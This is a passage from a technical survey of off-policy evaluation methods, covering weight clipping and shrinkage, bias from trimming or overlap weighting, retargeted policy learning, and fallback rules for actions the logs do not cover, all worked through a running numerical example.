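where the expectation runs over logged records. This is the average of the weight removed times the reward model's error, so shrinking costs little where the model is good. The variance is roughly E[ŵ²(r − μ̂)²]/n. Since the true errors are unknown, Su and colleagues choose ŵ to minimise upper bounds on the total error.

If the evaluator assumes only that no prediction is off by more than 1, the task for each context and action is to minimise 2λ(w − ŵ) + ŵ², where λ sets the balance between bias and variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives ŵ = λ, unless w is already smaller. The solution is therefore

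ŵ = min(λ, w),

which is ordinary clipping. Su and colleagues call this pessimistic shrinkage. Their optimistic version uses a bound that tightens as the reward model's fit improves, and gives

ŵ = λw / (w² + λ).

With λ = 100, a weight of 2 becomes 1.9, a weight of 10 becomes 5 and a weight of 100 becomes about 1. The rarest actions therefore get less weight than moderately rare ones, and the estimate relies on the model for them.

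Su and colleagues compared the methods under 108 conditions, combining nine datasets with six logging policies and two kinds of reward. To compare the two forms of shrinkage, clipping and optimistic shrinkage, they chose λ in hindsight. With an ordinary fitted reward model, clipping was significantly more accurate in 58 conditions and optimistic shrinkage in 28. With no reward model, the counts were 21 for clipping and 51 for optimistic shrinkage. This pattern is the reverse of what the names suggest and is a good reason to consider both.

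The best way to fit the reward model also depended on whether the weights were shrunk. Without shrinkage, equal weights or ordinary importance weights worked well. With shrinkage, squared importance weights were best or statistically tied for best in 62 conditions, compared with 44 for equal weights.

When a data-driven rule chose the amount of shrinkage, the new estimator beat SWITCH and the other baselines in most conditions. One version of the rule added a safety margin of two standard errors to the estimated bias. This version did far better than the other methods when rewards were deterministic but much worse when they were noisy, so Su and colleagues recommend the version without the margin. In a separate test with ranked lists of five documents, shrinkage cut the mean squared error by a factor of at least 1.5. Choosing λ in hindsight cut the error much further, which suggests that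 the main weakness is how λ is tuned.

### Choosing a cap in practice

Saito, Udagawa and colleagues (2021) make a related criticism of the usual tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Off-Policy Evaluation*. Nearly all papers report an estimator's error for only one group of settings and one candidate policy, so a practitioner can't tell how much the result depends on those choices. Saito and colleagues recommend varying the settings, the candidate policy and the random seed, then comparing the full distributions of errors.

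How much the cap matters depends on how large the weights can get. Li tried caps of 5, 10 and 50 in the benchmark where every propensity was at least 0.02. Caps of 10 and 50 did not measurably change the average error of IPS, and a cap of 5 slightly increased it. Li concludes that clipping can't substitute for overlap when weights are already bounded, but is worth using when they are not. *Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of advertising systems, simulated seven levels of overlap and found that caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within about half a percentage point of one another. Where the effective sample size was 20% to 40% of the records, all three caps reduced the error by 4 to 8 points compared with no weighting.

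Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2024), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that theoretical rules for choosing a cap are often too cautious, and propose cross-validation instead. They split the log at random many times, each time computing the clipped estimate on one part and an unbiased estimate, such as plain IPS, on the other. They then choose the cap with the smallest average squared difference between the two estimates. They also use the method to choose between estimators, and report that it was more accurate than earlier techniques on nine datasets.

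Cross-validation can't detect missing support, though, because both parts of the log have the same gap. In the example, plain IPS approaches 0.66 on the validation part. Given enough data, the procedure would select an estimator that sets the success rate of automatic action on rare cases to 0 over one that correctly predicts 0.1. If the evaluator counted failures instead of successes, the procedure would select an estimator that sets the failure rate there to 0.

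### Decisions in several steps

Large weights are a much bigger problem when a system makes a sequence of decisions, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at each step. If the old policy acts with probability one half at each step and the candidate always acts, a ten-step sequence that matches the candidate has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and only about one logged sequence in a thousand matches.

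*Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap* (Mehrabi and Wager, 2024) studies systems in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The evaluator can then replace the long product with the weight for each record's own action multiplied by a ratio ω(s). This ratio is how often the candidate would visit state s in the long run divided by how often the old policy does, and it can be unbounded. For example, if the candidate lets more people into a queue, very long queues may be far more common than under the old policy.

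Their truncated doubly robust estimator caps ω(s) and lets the cap rise with the number of recorded steps, T. The accuracy depends on how often the ratio is very large. They measure this with a number δ > 0 for which, under the old policy,

P(ω(s) ≥ y) ≤ C / y^(1+δ)

for some constant C and every y > 0. A larger δ means that extreme ratios are rarer. If the estimates of ω and of future rewards are accurate enough, the mean squared error shrinks at these rates:

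| Tail of the ratio | Suitable cap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| δ > 1 | √T or higher | 1/T |
| δ = 1 | √T | log T / T |
| 0 < δ < 1 | T^(1/(1+δ)) | 1/T^(2δ/(1+δ)) |

So the estimate is consistent in all three cases, but it converges more slowly when δ is below 1. Mehrabi and Wager also show that δ = 1/(ζt₀) is guaranteed to work if no action has a weight above e^ζ and the influence of the starting state shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/t₀) at each step. If t₀ = 1, this influence falls to 37% or less of its previous value at each step. With action weights up to 2, δ is then 1.44 and the usual rate applies. With weights up to 10, δ is 0.43, and halving the typical error takes about ten times as much data instead of four. No estimator can guarantee a better rate for every such system, apart from a logarithmic factor at δ = 1.

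Truncation substantially reduced the error in Mehrabi and Wager's simulations. The truncated estimator had a lower mean squared error than the ordinary doubly robust one in a chain of 20 states run for between 500 and 62,500 steps, and in a queue where the old policy took the candidate's action 10% of the time and ω had no upper limit. In a third simulation, with logs of 500 steps, the ordinary estimator's bias and variance grew as arrivals became more frequent, while the truncated estimator stayed much more accurate. However, both estimators used the exact ω, which an evaluator would have to estimate.

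The theory also requires every action weight to be bounded, so it doesn't cover actions that the old policy never took. Truncation therefore handles states that the old policy seldom reached, but not actions that it never took in those states.

### Bounds with a term for missing overlap

Some recent error bounds state the cost of missing support explicitly. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, estimate the whole distribution of rewards under a candidate, so that an operator can judge it by its worst outcomes as well as its average. For a candidate that always takes the same action in a given context, let r_π be the share of records in contexts where the old policy never took that action. With known propensities, the largest error in the estimated cumulative distribution is, with probability at least 1 − η, no more than

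(s + 1)·√((8/n)·log(8/η)) + 2·log(8/η)/(3np) + r_π.

Here s² is the sum of 1/π₀ over the records with support, divided by n, and p is the smallest positive propensity of the candidate's action. As the log grows, the first two terms shrink and the last term approaches the unsupported share.

When the reward is 0 or 1, the distribution depends only on the failure rate, so this bounds the error in that rate. For the always-acting candidate in the example, the 95% confidence bound is about 0.75 with 1,000 records, 0.16 with 100,000 and 0.106 with ten million. It can't fall below 0.1, the share of rare cases.

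Wan and colleagues assign the worst possible reward to the unsupported records, because the estimator needs some value for them. The estimated failure rate then tends to 0.34, the upper end of the two-interval method's range, while the true rate is 0.33. Their learning algorithm picks the policy with the best lower confidence bound on performance, so it penalises policies for unsupported decisions without excluding those policies. An earlier method they build on gives every policy with a gap in support an infinite penalty.

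They also derive a bound for a doubly robust version, in which the reward model's average error on the unsupported records replaces r_π. If the model is good, this error can be much smaller than 0.1, but the evaluator can't calculate it from the log.

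## When does an answer for well-covered cases hold for everyone?

An operator who releases the candidate policy applies it to every case, including those that trimming drops and those that overlap weighting gives less weight. Whether an estimate from either method holds for all cases depends on how the candidate's advantage varies with coverage.

### The gap as a covariance

Let δ(x) be the candidate's advantage in context x, meaning its expected reward there minus the old policy's:

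δ(x) = Σₐ [π(a|x) − π₀(a|x)] μ(a,x).

The full answer is E[δ(x)], the average advantage over all cases. With weights h(x) on contexts, the weighted answer is E[h(x)δ(x)]/E[h(x)]. Subtracting one from the other gives

E[hδ]/E[h] − E[δ] = (E[hδ] − E[h]·E[δ]) / E[h] = Cov(h,δ) / E[h].

So the weighted answer is too high when the candidate does better in well-covered contexts, and too low when it does worse there. In the running example, with overlap weights, the two columns on the right rise and fall together:

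| Type of case | Share | Weight h | Advantage δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Unclear | 30% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Rare | 10% | 0 | −0.60 |

The average weight is 0.177, the average advantage is −0.057 and the average of their product is 0.0051. Their covariance is therefore 0.0051 + 0.177 × 0.057 = 0.0152. Dividing by 0.177 gives 0.086, which is the gap between the true difference of −0.057 and the overlap-weighted difference of +0.029.

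For trimming, h is 1 for the cases kept and 0 for the rest. If q is the share kept, the formula becomes

(1 − q) × (average advantage among cases kept − average advantage among cases dropped).

Dropping the rare cases gives 0.1 × (0.003 + 0.6) = 0.060, as before.

The gap is also the product of three numbers: the correlation between h and δ, the standard deviation of h divided by its mean, and the standard deviation of δ. Lu and colleagues note that a trial that assigns both actions evenly has no gap, however much the effects vary, because h is constant.

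Only the second number is available before anyone looks at rewards. It is 0.52 in the example, and Kallus uses the same ratio to measure the worst bias that reweighting could cause. The standard deviation of δ is 0.19, so the gap could have been at most 0.10. The actual gap, 0.086, is close to that maximum because the correlation is 0.85.

Barnard and colleagues propose a permutation test for whether the weighted population differs detectably from the original one. They acknowledge that a detectable difference shows only that a mismatch is possible, since the mismatch also depends on how the effect varies. In their simulations, the treatment effect was highest where overlap was best. It fell from 2 at even odds of treatment to 0 at the extremes in a milder version, and from 3 to −1 in a stronger one. With fairly poor overlap, inverse propensity weighting and overlap weighting both had large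 errors as estimates of the whole-population effect in the milder version. In the stronger version, overlap weighting had a much larger error than inverse propensity weighting, and most of that error came from the mismatch.

### Three conditions

If the advantage δ is the same in every context, its covariance with any weight is zero, so the answer for well-covered cases holds for everyone. Simulations sometimes assume a constant treatment effect, as in the first two designs of *Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022).

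Even if acting has the same effect in every case, a comparison of two policies on well-covered cases may not hold for all cases. Suppose acting raised the success rate by 0.1 in every type of case. The always-acting candidate's advantage would be 0.1 on rare cases but only 0.05 on routine ones, because the old policy already acts on half of those. Overlap weighting would estimate the overall advantage at 0.056, when the true value is 0.067. The estimate would have the right sign, and the evaluator could recover the true size by multiplying the effect of 0.1 by the 67% of cases in which the decision changes.

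Knowing how the action works could justify assuming that its effect is the same for every case. If the reward were handling cost and each automatic decision saved the same fee, the saving would be the same on rare cases as on routine ones. Effects on success rates are seldom this uniform. An experiment that included the poorly covered cases would be better evidence. For the Windows feature, for example, a randomised sample showed nearly equal effects before and after trimming.

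**An advantage unrelated to coverage.** The advantage may vary between cases as long as it doesn't vary with h. This is plausible when the cause of the coverage gap has nothing to do with the advantage. Suppose the old system sent every case whose account number ended in 7 to a person, to keep staff in practice. The log would contain no automatic actions on those cases, but they would be a typical tenth of the caseload, so dropping them would leave the average advantage unchanged. If the evaluator removed the final digit from the context, support would be complete.

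The best evidence for this condition is the code or rule that created the gap. Comparing referral outcomes between covered and uncovered cases is weak evidence, even though the log has them for both. In the running example, the rare cases differ from the others only in what happens when the system acts. Referral succeeds 70% of the time in all three types of case, so comparing referral outcomes would not reveal the difference.

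If the candidate and the old policy make the same choices wherever coverage is missing, δ is zero in those cases. The trimmed difference then has the right sign but is slightly too large in magnitude, because it leaves out cases where nothing changes. Multiplying it by the share of cases kept gives the full difference exactly. For a candidate that acts on routine and unclear cases but refers the rare ones, the full difference is 0.0033 × 0.9 ≈ 0.003.

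The condition is not enough for overlap weights, because they also change the relative weight of the covered cases. They would still give this candidate a lead of 0.029, almost ten times the true figure.

An evaluator can check this condition without reward data by running both policies on the logged contexts and comparing their choices. Relying on it still assumes that the same choice brings the same reward under both policies, which could be false if fewer referrals gave staff more time for each one.

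The log can't establish either of the other two conditions when support is missing. If acting on rare cases succeeds 10% of the time, the candidate is 5.7 points worse than the old policy. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the candidate is 2.3 points better. The old policy never acts on rare cases, so the logs have the same distribution either way, and no calculation on them can distinguish the two cases.

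Covered cases can provide evidence that a candidate policy's advantage is not constant. Here, the candidate gains on routine cases and loses on unclear ones. Covered cases can also reveal a trend in the effect. *How, and For Whom, Does Higher Education Increase Voting?* plots the estimated effect of college attendance on voting by people's propensity to attend, and finds the largest effects among those least likely to go. A flat line in such a plot would make it more reasonable to extend an estimate to poorly covered cases, but extending it beyond the data would still require an assumption.

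Barnard and colleagues reanalysed data on right heart catheterisation, an invasive procedure for measuring heart function, in 5,735 critically ill patients. They found little sign that its effect on survival varied, and suggest that estimand mismatch may therefore matter less in these data. That is reasonable for patients like those who had the procedure. But many of the estimated propensities were close to zero, and treated patients are scarce there, so the data provide the least evidence about variation where the overlap weights are smallest.

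### Which way the error runs

Even without knowing the size of the gap, an evaluator may be able to argue for its direction. The covariance can be written as

Cov(h,δ) = ½ E[ (h(x) − h(x′)) (δ(x) − δ(x′)) ],

where x and x′ are two contexts drawn independently. If the better-covered context of any pair is also the one where the candidate has the larger advantage, no product is negative, and the weighted answer can only be too high.

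Competent operators tend to create this pattern, because they hold a system back where they expect it to fail. If they are right, a candidate that acts everywhere has its worst results exactly where the log has the fewest records. Their judgement needn't be perfect. For trimming, it is enough that the candidate does worse on average in the dropped cases than in the kept ones. (The pattern can bend at the other end of the range. Where the old policy almost always acted, a candidate that always acts has hardly any advantage left to gain.)

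In *Results of Multivariable Logistic Regression, Propensity Matching, Propensity Adjustment, and Propensity-based Weighting*, Kurth, Walker and colleagues studied 6,269 patients with ischaemic stroke from a German registry, 212 of whom received the clot-dissolving drug tissue plasminogen activator. The table, condensed from their results, groups patients by how likely they were to receive the drug.

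| Percentile of propensity | Patients treated | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 and above | 36 | 8% | 27% |
| 95 to 99 | 73 | 18% | 15% |
| 90 to 95 | 55 | 15% | 7% |
| 75 to 90 | 31 | 10% | 9% |
| 10 to 75 | 17 | 41% | 4% |
| Below 10 | 0 | – | 2% |

Kurth and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to estimate how a treatment affected the risk of death in stroke patients. Over all patients, the odds ratio was 10.77, where 1 would mean no effect. After they dropped everyone with a propensity for treatment below 5%, which left 978 patients, it was 1.09. A hospital that planned to treat every stroke patient would draw very different conclusions from the two figures, and the reassuring one excludes low-propensity patients whom the hospital would treat.

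The odds ratio of 10.77 is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 2.47 to 47.04, and the high risk at low propensities is based on seven deaths among 17 treated patients. Kurth and colleagues offer two explanations for those deaths. The patients may have had recorded conditions that made the drug dangerous for them, in which case treating everyone would be harmful and the trimmed estimate understates that harm. Or doctors may have used the drug as a last resort on patients who were sicker than the records showed, in which case the large odds ratio reflects confounding. Randomised trials gave a pooled relative risk of death of 1.16, close to the trimmed estimate, but they can't show which explanation is right because they would have excluded most of the low-propensity patients.

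Selection can also act on people or places instead of individual decisions. Andrews and Oster (2017) derive a covariance of the same kind in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, for randomised trials whose participants are not typical. In one of their examples, a Chinese firm tested working from home on volunteers and found large gains in productivity. If the volunteers were people who expected to work well at home, the result overstates what the firm would gain by having everyone work from home.

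Andrews and Oster suggest first adjusting for the recorded differences between participants and the rest, then scaling up the adjustment. If recorded variables explain only half of the covariance between participation and the effect, the total bias is roughly twice what the adjustment removes. Analysts have to judge the share explained, because they can't estimate it from the data. Andrews and Oster also assume that every type of person had some chance of taking part, so the method doesn't apply to cases the old policy always referred.

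The energy-saving programme Opower had larger effects at early sites than at later ones, even after adjustment for recorded differences. According to a World Bank article on site selection, the early sites had unusually many households that cared about conservation. An evaluator with data from only those sites would have overestimated the programme's effect at the later ones.

But people also avoid actions for reasons other than an expected bad result, as the same stroke drug shows. *Management of Acute Stroke in the Older Person* reports that the drug's first licence excluded patients over 80 because the trials behind it had not enrolled them. Most European regulators did not approve the drug for this group until 2018, according to *Safe Implementation of Treatments in Stroke*. Habit reinforced the rule. *Stroke in Older Survivors of Ischemic Stroke* lists advanced age as the second most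 common reason doctors withhold the drug, possibly because they fear bleeding in the brain.

The third International Stroke Trial then enrolled 3,035 patients, 53% of them over 80, and found a greater benefit in patients over 80 than in younger ones (p = 0.029 for the difference). A pooled analysis of trials found equal benefit in the two groups. If a hospital had followed the licence, its estimate from patients under 80 would have been about right for older patients, or slightly too pessimistic. Finding this out required a trial that treated patients over 80, because the hospital's own records would have included no treated patients of that age.

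The people least likely to receive a treatment can even be the ones who benefit most from it. *The Value of an Incomplete Degree* describes work by Brand and Xie in which the people least likely to attend college gained most from it, because their prospects without a degree were poor. Overlap weights would give those people little weight and so understate the average gain.

The same thing would happen in the running example if a regulation had kept the old policy from acting on rare cases and acting succeeded on 90% of them. Trimming would show the candidate ahead by 0.3 points when it was really 2.3 points better. The evaluator therefore needs to find out why the old policy avoided an action. If its designers had tested the action on rare cases and seen it fail, the weighted answer is probably too favourable. If they were saving money or following a rule written for another purpose, the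 answer could be wrong in either direction.

### Learning a policy on a different population

Changing the population can be harmless for one task, policy learning, even if the advantage varies with coverage. Policy learning aims to find a good policy rather than measure one. Kallus applies the change to this task and calls it retargeting. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) describes retargeting as a standard way to handle low overlap in the related task of predicting an action's effect in each context.

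Let Π₀ be the class of policies the learner may choose from, such as all linear rules. Suppose Π₀ contains at least one policy that takes the best action in every context, called an unconstrained optimum. Kallus proves that the policies in Π₀ with the highest weighted value are exactly those optima, for any strictly positive weights.

The proof looks at how far each policy falls short of the best possible weighted value,

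E[ w(x) Σₐ π(a|x) (maxₐ′ μ(a′,x) − μ(a,x)) ].

A policy's shortfall in each context is zero or positive, because no action beats the best one. The total shortfall is zero only if the policy takes a best action in essentially every context, and this remains true when the contexts are given different positive weights. Since some policy in the class has zero total shortfall, the same policies are optimal under any positive weights. The learner can therefore choose the weights that make the value easiest to estimate, which are the overlap weights when there are two actions and equal noise.

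Kallus tested this in simulations with two actions, two context variables and linear policies. Both the benefit of one action and the old policy's probability of taking it rose with the first variable, so the benefit was clearly related to coverage. When the best policy was linear, retargeting cut the average shortfall on the original population by about a factor of ten. When it was nonlinear, retargeting still helped in moderate-sized samples, but the ordinary doubly robust method did slightly better in the largest ones. These results also held when the test population was more concentrated or more spread out than the training population.

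Much of the success in this simulation comes from considering only linear policies. A straight boundary learned in the well-covered region can be extended to the rest, and this strong extrapolation works because the simulation's true boundary is straight. Using Kallus's lemma still requires an assumption about poorly covered cases, which is made through the choice of policy class.

The second test used a French experiment with 43,977 unemployed people, who received either standard services or the offer of intensive counselling from a public or a private agency. The reward was 1 for finding work within six months and 0 otherwise, minus the average success rate of the programme assigned. A policy that gave everyone the same programme would therefore score about zero.

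In each of 1,440 repetitions, Kallus drew a random fifth of the people for training and divided them into thirds by a score based on job experience, type of work sought and risk of long-term unemployment. In each third, Kallus then removed a quarter of the people in one programme and seven-eighths of those in the other two, so that assignment in the training data was no longer random. Kallus measured the learned policies on the remaining four-fifths, where assignment was still random.

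| Learning method | Ordinary value | Retargeted value | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 2.09 | 2.65 | 27% |
| Doubly robust | 1.14 | 1.93 | 70% |
| Direct method | −3.42 | −3.42 | 0% |

The values are in the article's units, with standard errors of at most 0.006. The direct method did worse than giving everyone the same programme, and retargeting didn't improve it, which Kallus takes as a sign that the reward model fitted badly. For the other two methods, the gain is good evidence that retargeting finds better policies when coverage is thin. Every programme still appeared in every third, so the test did not cover missing support.

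Kallus used the retargeted objective only to pick the policies. The values in the table come from held-back randomised data, weighted to represent the original population. An evaluator deciding on a release usually has no held-back experiment, and the lemma gives no reason to expect a policy's value under the retargeted objective to match its real value.

The lemma also doesn't cover a comparison between two fixed policies that both make mistakes. If the old policy in the running example had acted on 1% of rare cases, every overlap weight would be positive and the lemma would apply.

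| Policy | Value over all cases | Overlap-weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on routine cases, refers the rest | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| Old policy | 0.726 | 0.741 |
| Always acts | 0.670 | 0.766 |

The top policy takes the best action in every type of case, so it ranks first in both columns, as the lemma implies. The other two policies swap ranks between the columns. Always acting goes wrong on unclear and rare cases, while the old policy goes wrong mainly by referring half of the routine ones. Overlap weights count routine cases most heavily, so they favor always acting. A release decision is usually a choice between two policies like these, neither of which is best in every type of case.

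The same thing happens in learning when the policy class is too small. If the learner could choose only between always acting and always referring, always referring would be better over all cases (0.70 against 0.67), but overlap weighting would choose always acting. Kallus accepts that retargeting then finds the best policy for the reweighted population, but still recommends it as a generally safe choice because the population at deployment usually differs somewhat from the training data anyway. That defence is fair when nobody knows which way the population will shift, but weaker when the operator knows that the candidate policy will be used on the same mix of cases as in the log.

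### When a weight reaches zero

The lemma's proof fails when a context has zero weight, because a bad action there no longer adds to the shortfall. In the original example, where the old policy never acts on rare cases, the best policy has the same overlap-weighted value as one that acts on routine and rare cases and refers the unclear ones. Over all cases, the best policy has a value of 0.76 and the other has a value of 0.70.

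The bound on a policy's shortfall in the original population weakens as the smallest weight approaches zero, and at zero there is no bound. Kallus shows that if the policy class contains an unconstrained optimum and the weights average 1, this shortfall is at most the weighted shortfall divided by the smallest weight. When the old policy acts on 1% of rare cases, the smallest weight is 0.056, so a weighted shortfall of one point could mean a shortfall of up to 18 points in the original population. Kallus considers this bound too loose to explain how well retargeting works in practice, and the simulations support that view.

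Giving the rare cases a small positive weight by hand would formally satisfy the lemma, but the learner would then have to estimate the value of acting on those cases, and the log contains no outcomes of doing so. A policy from a restricted class could still choose an action for them by extending a rule learned elsewhere. In the running example, a rule learned from the success of acting on routine cases would also act on the rare ones, where acting fails nine times in ten.

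## Can the release be limited to what the logs cover?

Trimming and overlap weighting keep the candidate policy and change the population. An operator can do the reverse, keeping the population and changing the policy. The candidate then decides in a set A of well-covered contexts, and the old policy goes on deciding everywhere else. The combined policy π_A has the value

V(π_A) = E[ 1(x∈A) Σₐ π(a|x) μ(a,x) ] + E[ 1(x∉A) Σₐ π₀(a|x) μ(a,x) ].

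An evaluator can estimate both parts from the log, because the first involves only actions the old policy sometimes took and the second is what the old policy already earns in the other contexts.

In the running example, suppose the candidate acts on routine and unclear cases while the old policy still handles the rare ones. Automatic actions on routine and unclear cases have their usual weights of 2 and 10, and every rare case has a weight of 1. In 1,000 typical records, the weighted count of successes is 240 × 2 + 18 × 10 + 70 = 730, a value of 0.730 compared with 0.727 for the old policy. The weighted count of failures is 60 × 2 + 12 × 10 + 30 = 270, so the two ways of coding the outcome now agree.

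Multiplying the trimmed estimate by the share of cases kept gives the gain from this limited release, 0.003, although the estimate was misleading about a full release. If the candidate decides only the routine cases, the value rises to 0.48 + 0.207 + 0.07 = 0.757. This narrower release is also easier to justify from a short log. With 1,000 records and a good reward model, a doubly robust estimate of its 0.030 lead has a standard error of about 0.011. For the wider release, the standard error is 0.027, nine times its 0.003 lead.

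*Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (McClean, Levis and colleagues, 2025) proves that a weighted effect of acting, with any weight f(x) between 0 and 1, can be calculated by comparing two policies. The first keeps every automatic action and changes each referral to an action with probability f(x). The second keeps every referral and changes each automatic action to a referral with the same probability. The difference in their values, divided by the difference in how often they act, is the f-weighted effect. For trimming, the two policies have values of 0.730 and 0.700 and differ in 90% of cases, so the effect is 0.030/0.9 = 0.033. Overlap weights never exceed 0.25, so the overlap-weighted effect also describes a change that an operator could make for the whole population, though a much smaller one than always acting.

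*Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption* (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010) describes restricting the sample and modifying the intervention as two ways to get an answer by departing from the original question. The second departure matters less in a release decision, because the operator can put the modified policy into service, whereas nobody can restrict incoming cases to those the old log covered.

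### Deciding where to fall back

Someone still has to choose A. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a rule based on counts. If a context-action pair has fewer records than some threshold, the new policy copies the old policy's probability for it. The new policy gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the best estimated reward. With 1,000 records and a threshold of 50, acting on unclear cases (30 records) and acting on rare ones (none) both fall below the threshold. The new policy therefore handles those cases as the old policy did and acts on routine ones, which gives a value of 0.757.

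With a threshold of 20, the 30 records of acting on unclear cases would be enough for the rule to consider acting on them. In about one log in seven, acting would then look better than referral by chance, and the rule would choose to act on every unclear case. Laroche and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse than the old policy the result can be, but in this example, even with a threshold of 50, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible reward. In practice the threshold has to be tuned. Laroche and colleagues repeated their tests on simulated problems 100,000 times, and the method beat earlier ones on average and in safety. A variant that may also lower the probability of poorly recorded actions did even better in most of the tests, although it has no safety guarantee. In the running example, that variant would usually stop acting on unclear cases and reach 0.76.

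Another approach is to defer wherever good policies disagree. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses half of the log to find policies that score close to the best, and lets the learned policy abstain in contexts where they differ. It then uses the other half to select the final version. This handles uncertainty about which action is better, but not missing support, because the method assumes strict overlap. Its error bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest propensity allowed. An operator could use the method within the contexts the log covers, after a separate check has removed the rest.

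Whatever the method, an evaluator who used rewards to choose A should estimate the gain on records not used in that choice. Otherwise, A will over-represent contexts where the candidate did well only by chance.

### Removing unsupported actions

With many actions, a context may have support for some of the candidate's choices but not others, and handing the whole context back to the old policy is wasteful. Sachdeva and colleagues consider removing only the unsupported actions and rescaling the rest:

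π̄(a|x) = π(a|x) · 1(a∉U(x)) / [ 1 − Σ_{a′∈U(x)} π(a′|x) ].

If a recommender gives 50% probability to an item the old policy never showed, and 30% and 20% to two items it did show, the restricted policy gives those two 60% and 40%. All its decisions are within the support of the logs, so IPS gives an unbiased estimate of its value.

The formula is undefined when the candidate puts all its probability on unsupported actions. For the always-acting candidate on a rare case, the numerator and denominator for referral are both 0. Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments avoid this because their policies are neural networks with softmax outputs, which give every action a nonzero probability. But if a candidate gives 99.9% to unsupported actions, the restricted policy depends entirely on how the candidate divided the remaining 0.1%, which its designers may never have examined.

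A release therefore needs an explicit fallback rule. A simple one hands the removed probability to the old policy:

π̃(a|x) = π(a|x) · 1(a∉U(x)) + π₀(a|x) · Σ_{a′∈U(x)} π(a′|x).

This policy is defined in every context and chooses only actions that the logs support. In the running example, it refers all the rare cases and has a value of 0.730.

### Limiting the unsupported share

Sachdeva and colleagues' other restriction applies to the class of policies from which a learning algorithm may choose. It admits only those whose unsupported share D is at most some limit κ:

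Π_κ = { π ∈ Π : D(π) ≤ κ }.

They motivate the cap on D with a worst-case result. For some reward patterns, even with unlimited data, plain IPS can select a policy that falls short of the best by at least the largest D in the class times the reward range. Capping D limits this shortfall.

The learner can enforce the limit by adding a constant k to every reward, since the average importance weight is 1 − D:

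E[ w(r + k) ] = E[wr] + k(1 − D).

A larger k penalizes a policy more for each unsupported decision. Suppose the reward is −1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Always acting has a true failure rate of 0.33, and the best policy, which acts on routine cases and refers the rest, has a rate of 0.24, but plain IPS scores both at −0.24. Adding k to every reward raises the score of always acting by 0.9k and that of the best policy by k, so any positive k ranks the best policy higher. The old policy (−0.273) ranks above always acting only if k is greater than 0.33.

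κ limits an average, which is a weakness when deciding on a release. With κ = 0.05, a policy could still act on half of the rare cases and lose three points of overall success, all on one type of case. A context-by-context fallback prevents this. The limit is also more useful for retraining a candidate policy than for judging a finished one, which can only pass or fail.

### How the restrictions performed

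Sachdeva and colleagues compared both restrictions with plain IPS, the direct method and estimators that fill in rewards for unsupported actions. They used CIFAR10, a set of images in ten classes, where the action is to choose a label and the reward is 1 if the label is correct. They also used credit-card records with 28 features, treating 20 as the context and the other 8 as the rewards for eight possible actions. For logging policies, they used lightly trained networks, which they made progressively more decisive. They then set every propensity below 0.01 to zero, which left up to about 80% of actions unsupported.

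Plain IPS got worse as support shrank. Removing unsupported actions also did poorly and improved least with more data, probably because the best action was often among those removed. The doubly robust estimator did well on both datasets, as did limiting the unsupported share. When Sachdeva and colleagues hid some input features from the reward model, the doubly robust estimator and the other methods that used the model became much worse. Limiting the unsupported share was unaffected because it needs no reward model.

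The learner still needs a value for k. Sachdeva and colleagues chose it on a separate log, scoring unsupported decisions with the reward observed for the old policy's rarest actions. On CIFAR10, the resulting policies labelled 88.4% of test images correctly when 43% of actions were unsupported and 84.7% when 81% were. Both results were within about half a percentage point of what the best choice of k could achieve. In the running example, however, this rule would assign a success rate of about 0.7 to acting on rare cases, because referral is the only action logged for them.

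Sachdeva and colleagues recommend limiting the unsupported share, especially if the reward model might be wrong. Tran-The and colleagues tested the same method and found it the worst of four, behind three that could try actions live. It did badly partly because they had removed actions at random, so good actions were as likely to be missing as bad ones. In Sachdeva and colleagues' tests, a trained network had removed the actions it considered unlikely to be right. So restriction lowers performance only slightly when the old policy had good reasons for avoiding actions, but substantially when it didn't.

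These experiments measure how good a policy an algorithm can learn. But an operator who already has a finished candidate is often choosing between a limited release and no release. In that case, even crudely removing the unsupported actions is worthwhile if the resulting policy beats the old one.

### Multiplying the odds

Instead of starting from the candidate and cutting it back, an operator can start from the old policy and shift it. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, proposes multiplying the odds of an action by a constant m. If the old policy acts with probability e(x), the shifted policy acts with probability

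q(x) = m·e(x) / [ m·e(x) + 1 − e(x) ].

The shift leaves propensities of 0 and 1 unchanged, so the shifted policy always stays within the support. Identifying its value therefore requires no condition on the propensities.

If m = 3, the odds of acting on routine cases rise from 0.5/0.5 = 1 under the old policy to 3, a probability of 0.75. On unclear cases they rise from 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 0.25. On rare cases they stay at zero. The success rates are then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.775 on routine cases, 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.675 on unclear cases and 0.7 on rare cases. Weighting these by each group's share of cases gives an overall success rate of 0.465 + 0.2025 + 0.07 = 0.7375.

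| Odds of acting multiplied by | Acts on routine | Acts on unclear | Acts on rare | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (old policy) | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.727 |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 0 | 0.738 |
| 6 | 86% | 40% | 0 | 0.739 |
| 20 | 95% | 69% | 0 | 0.736 |
| No upper limit | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.730 |

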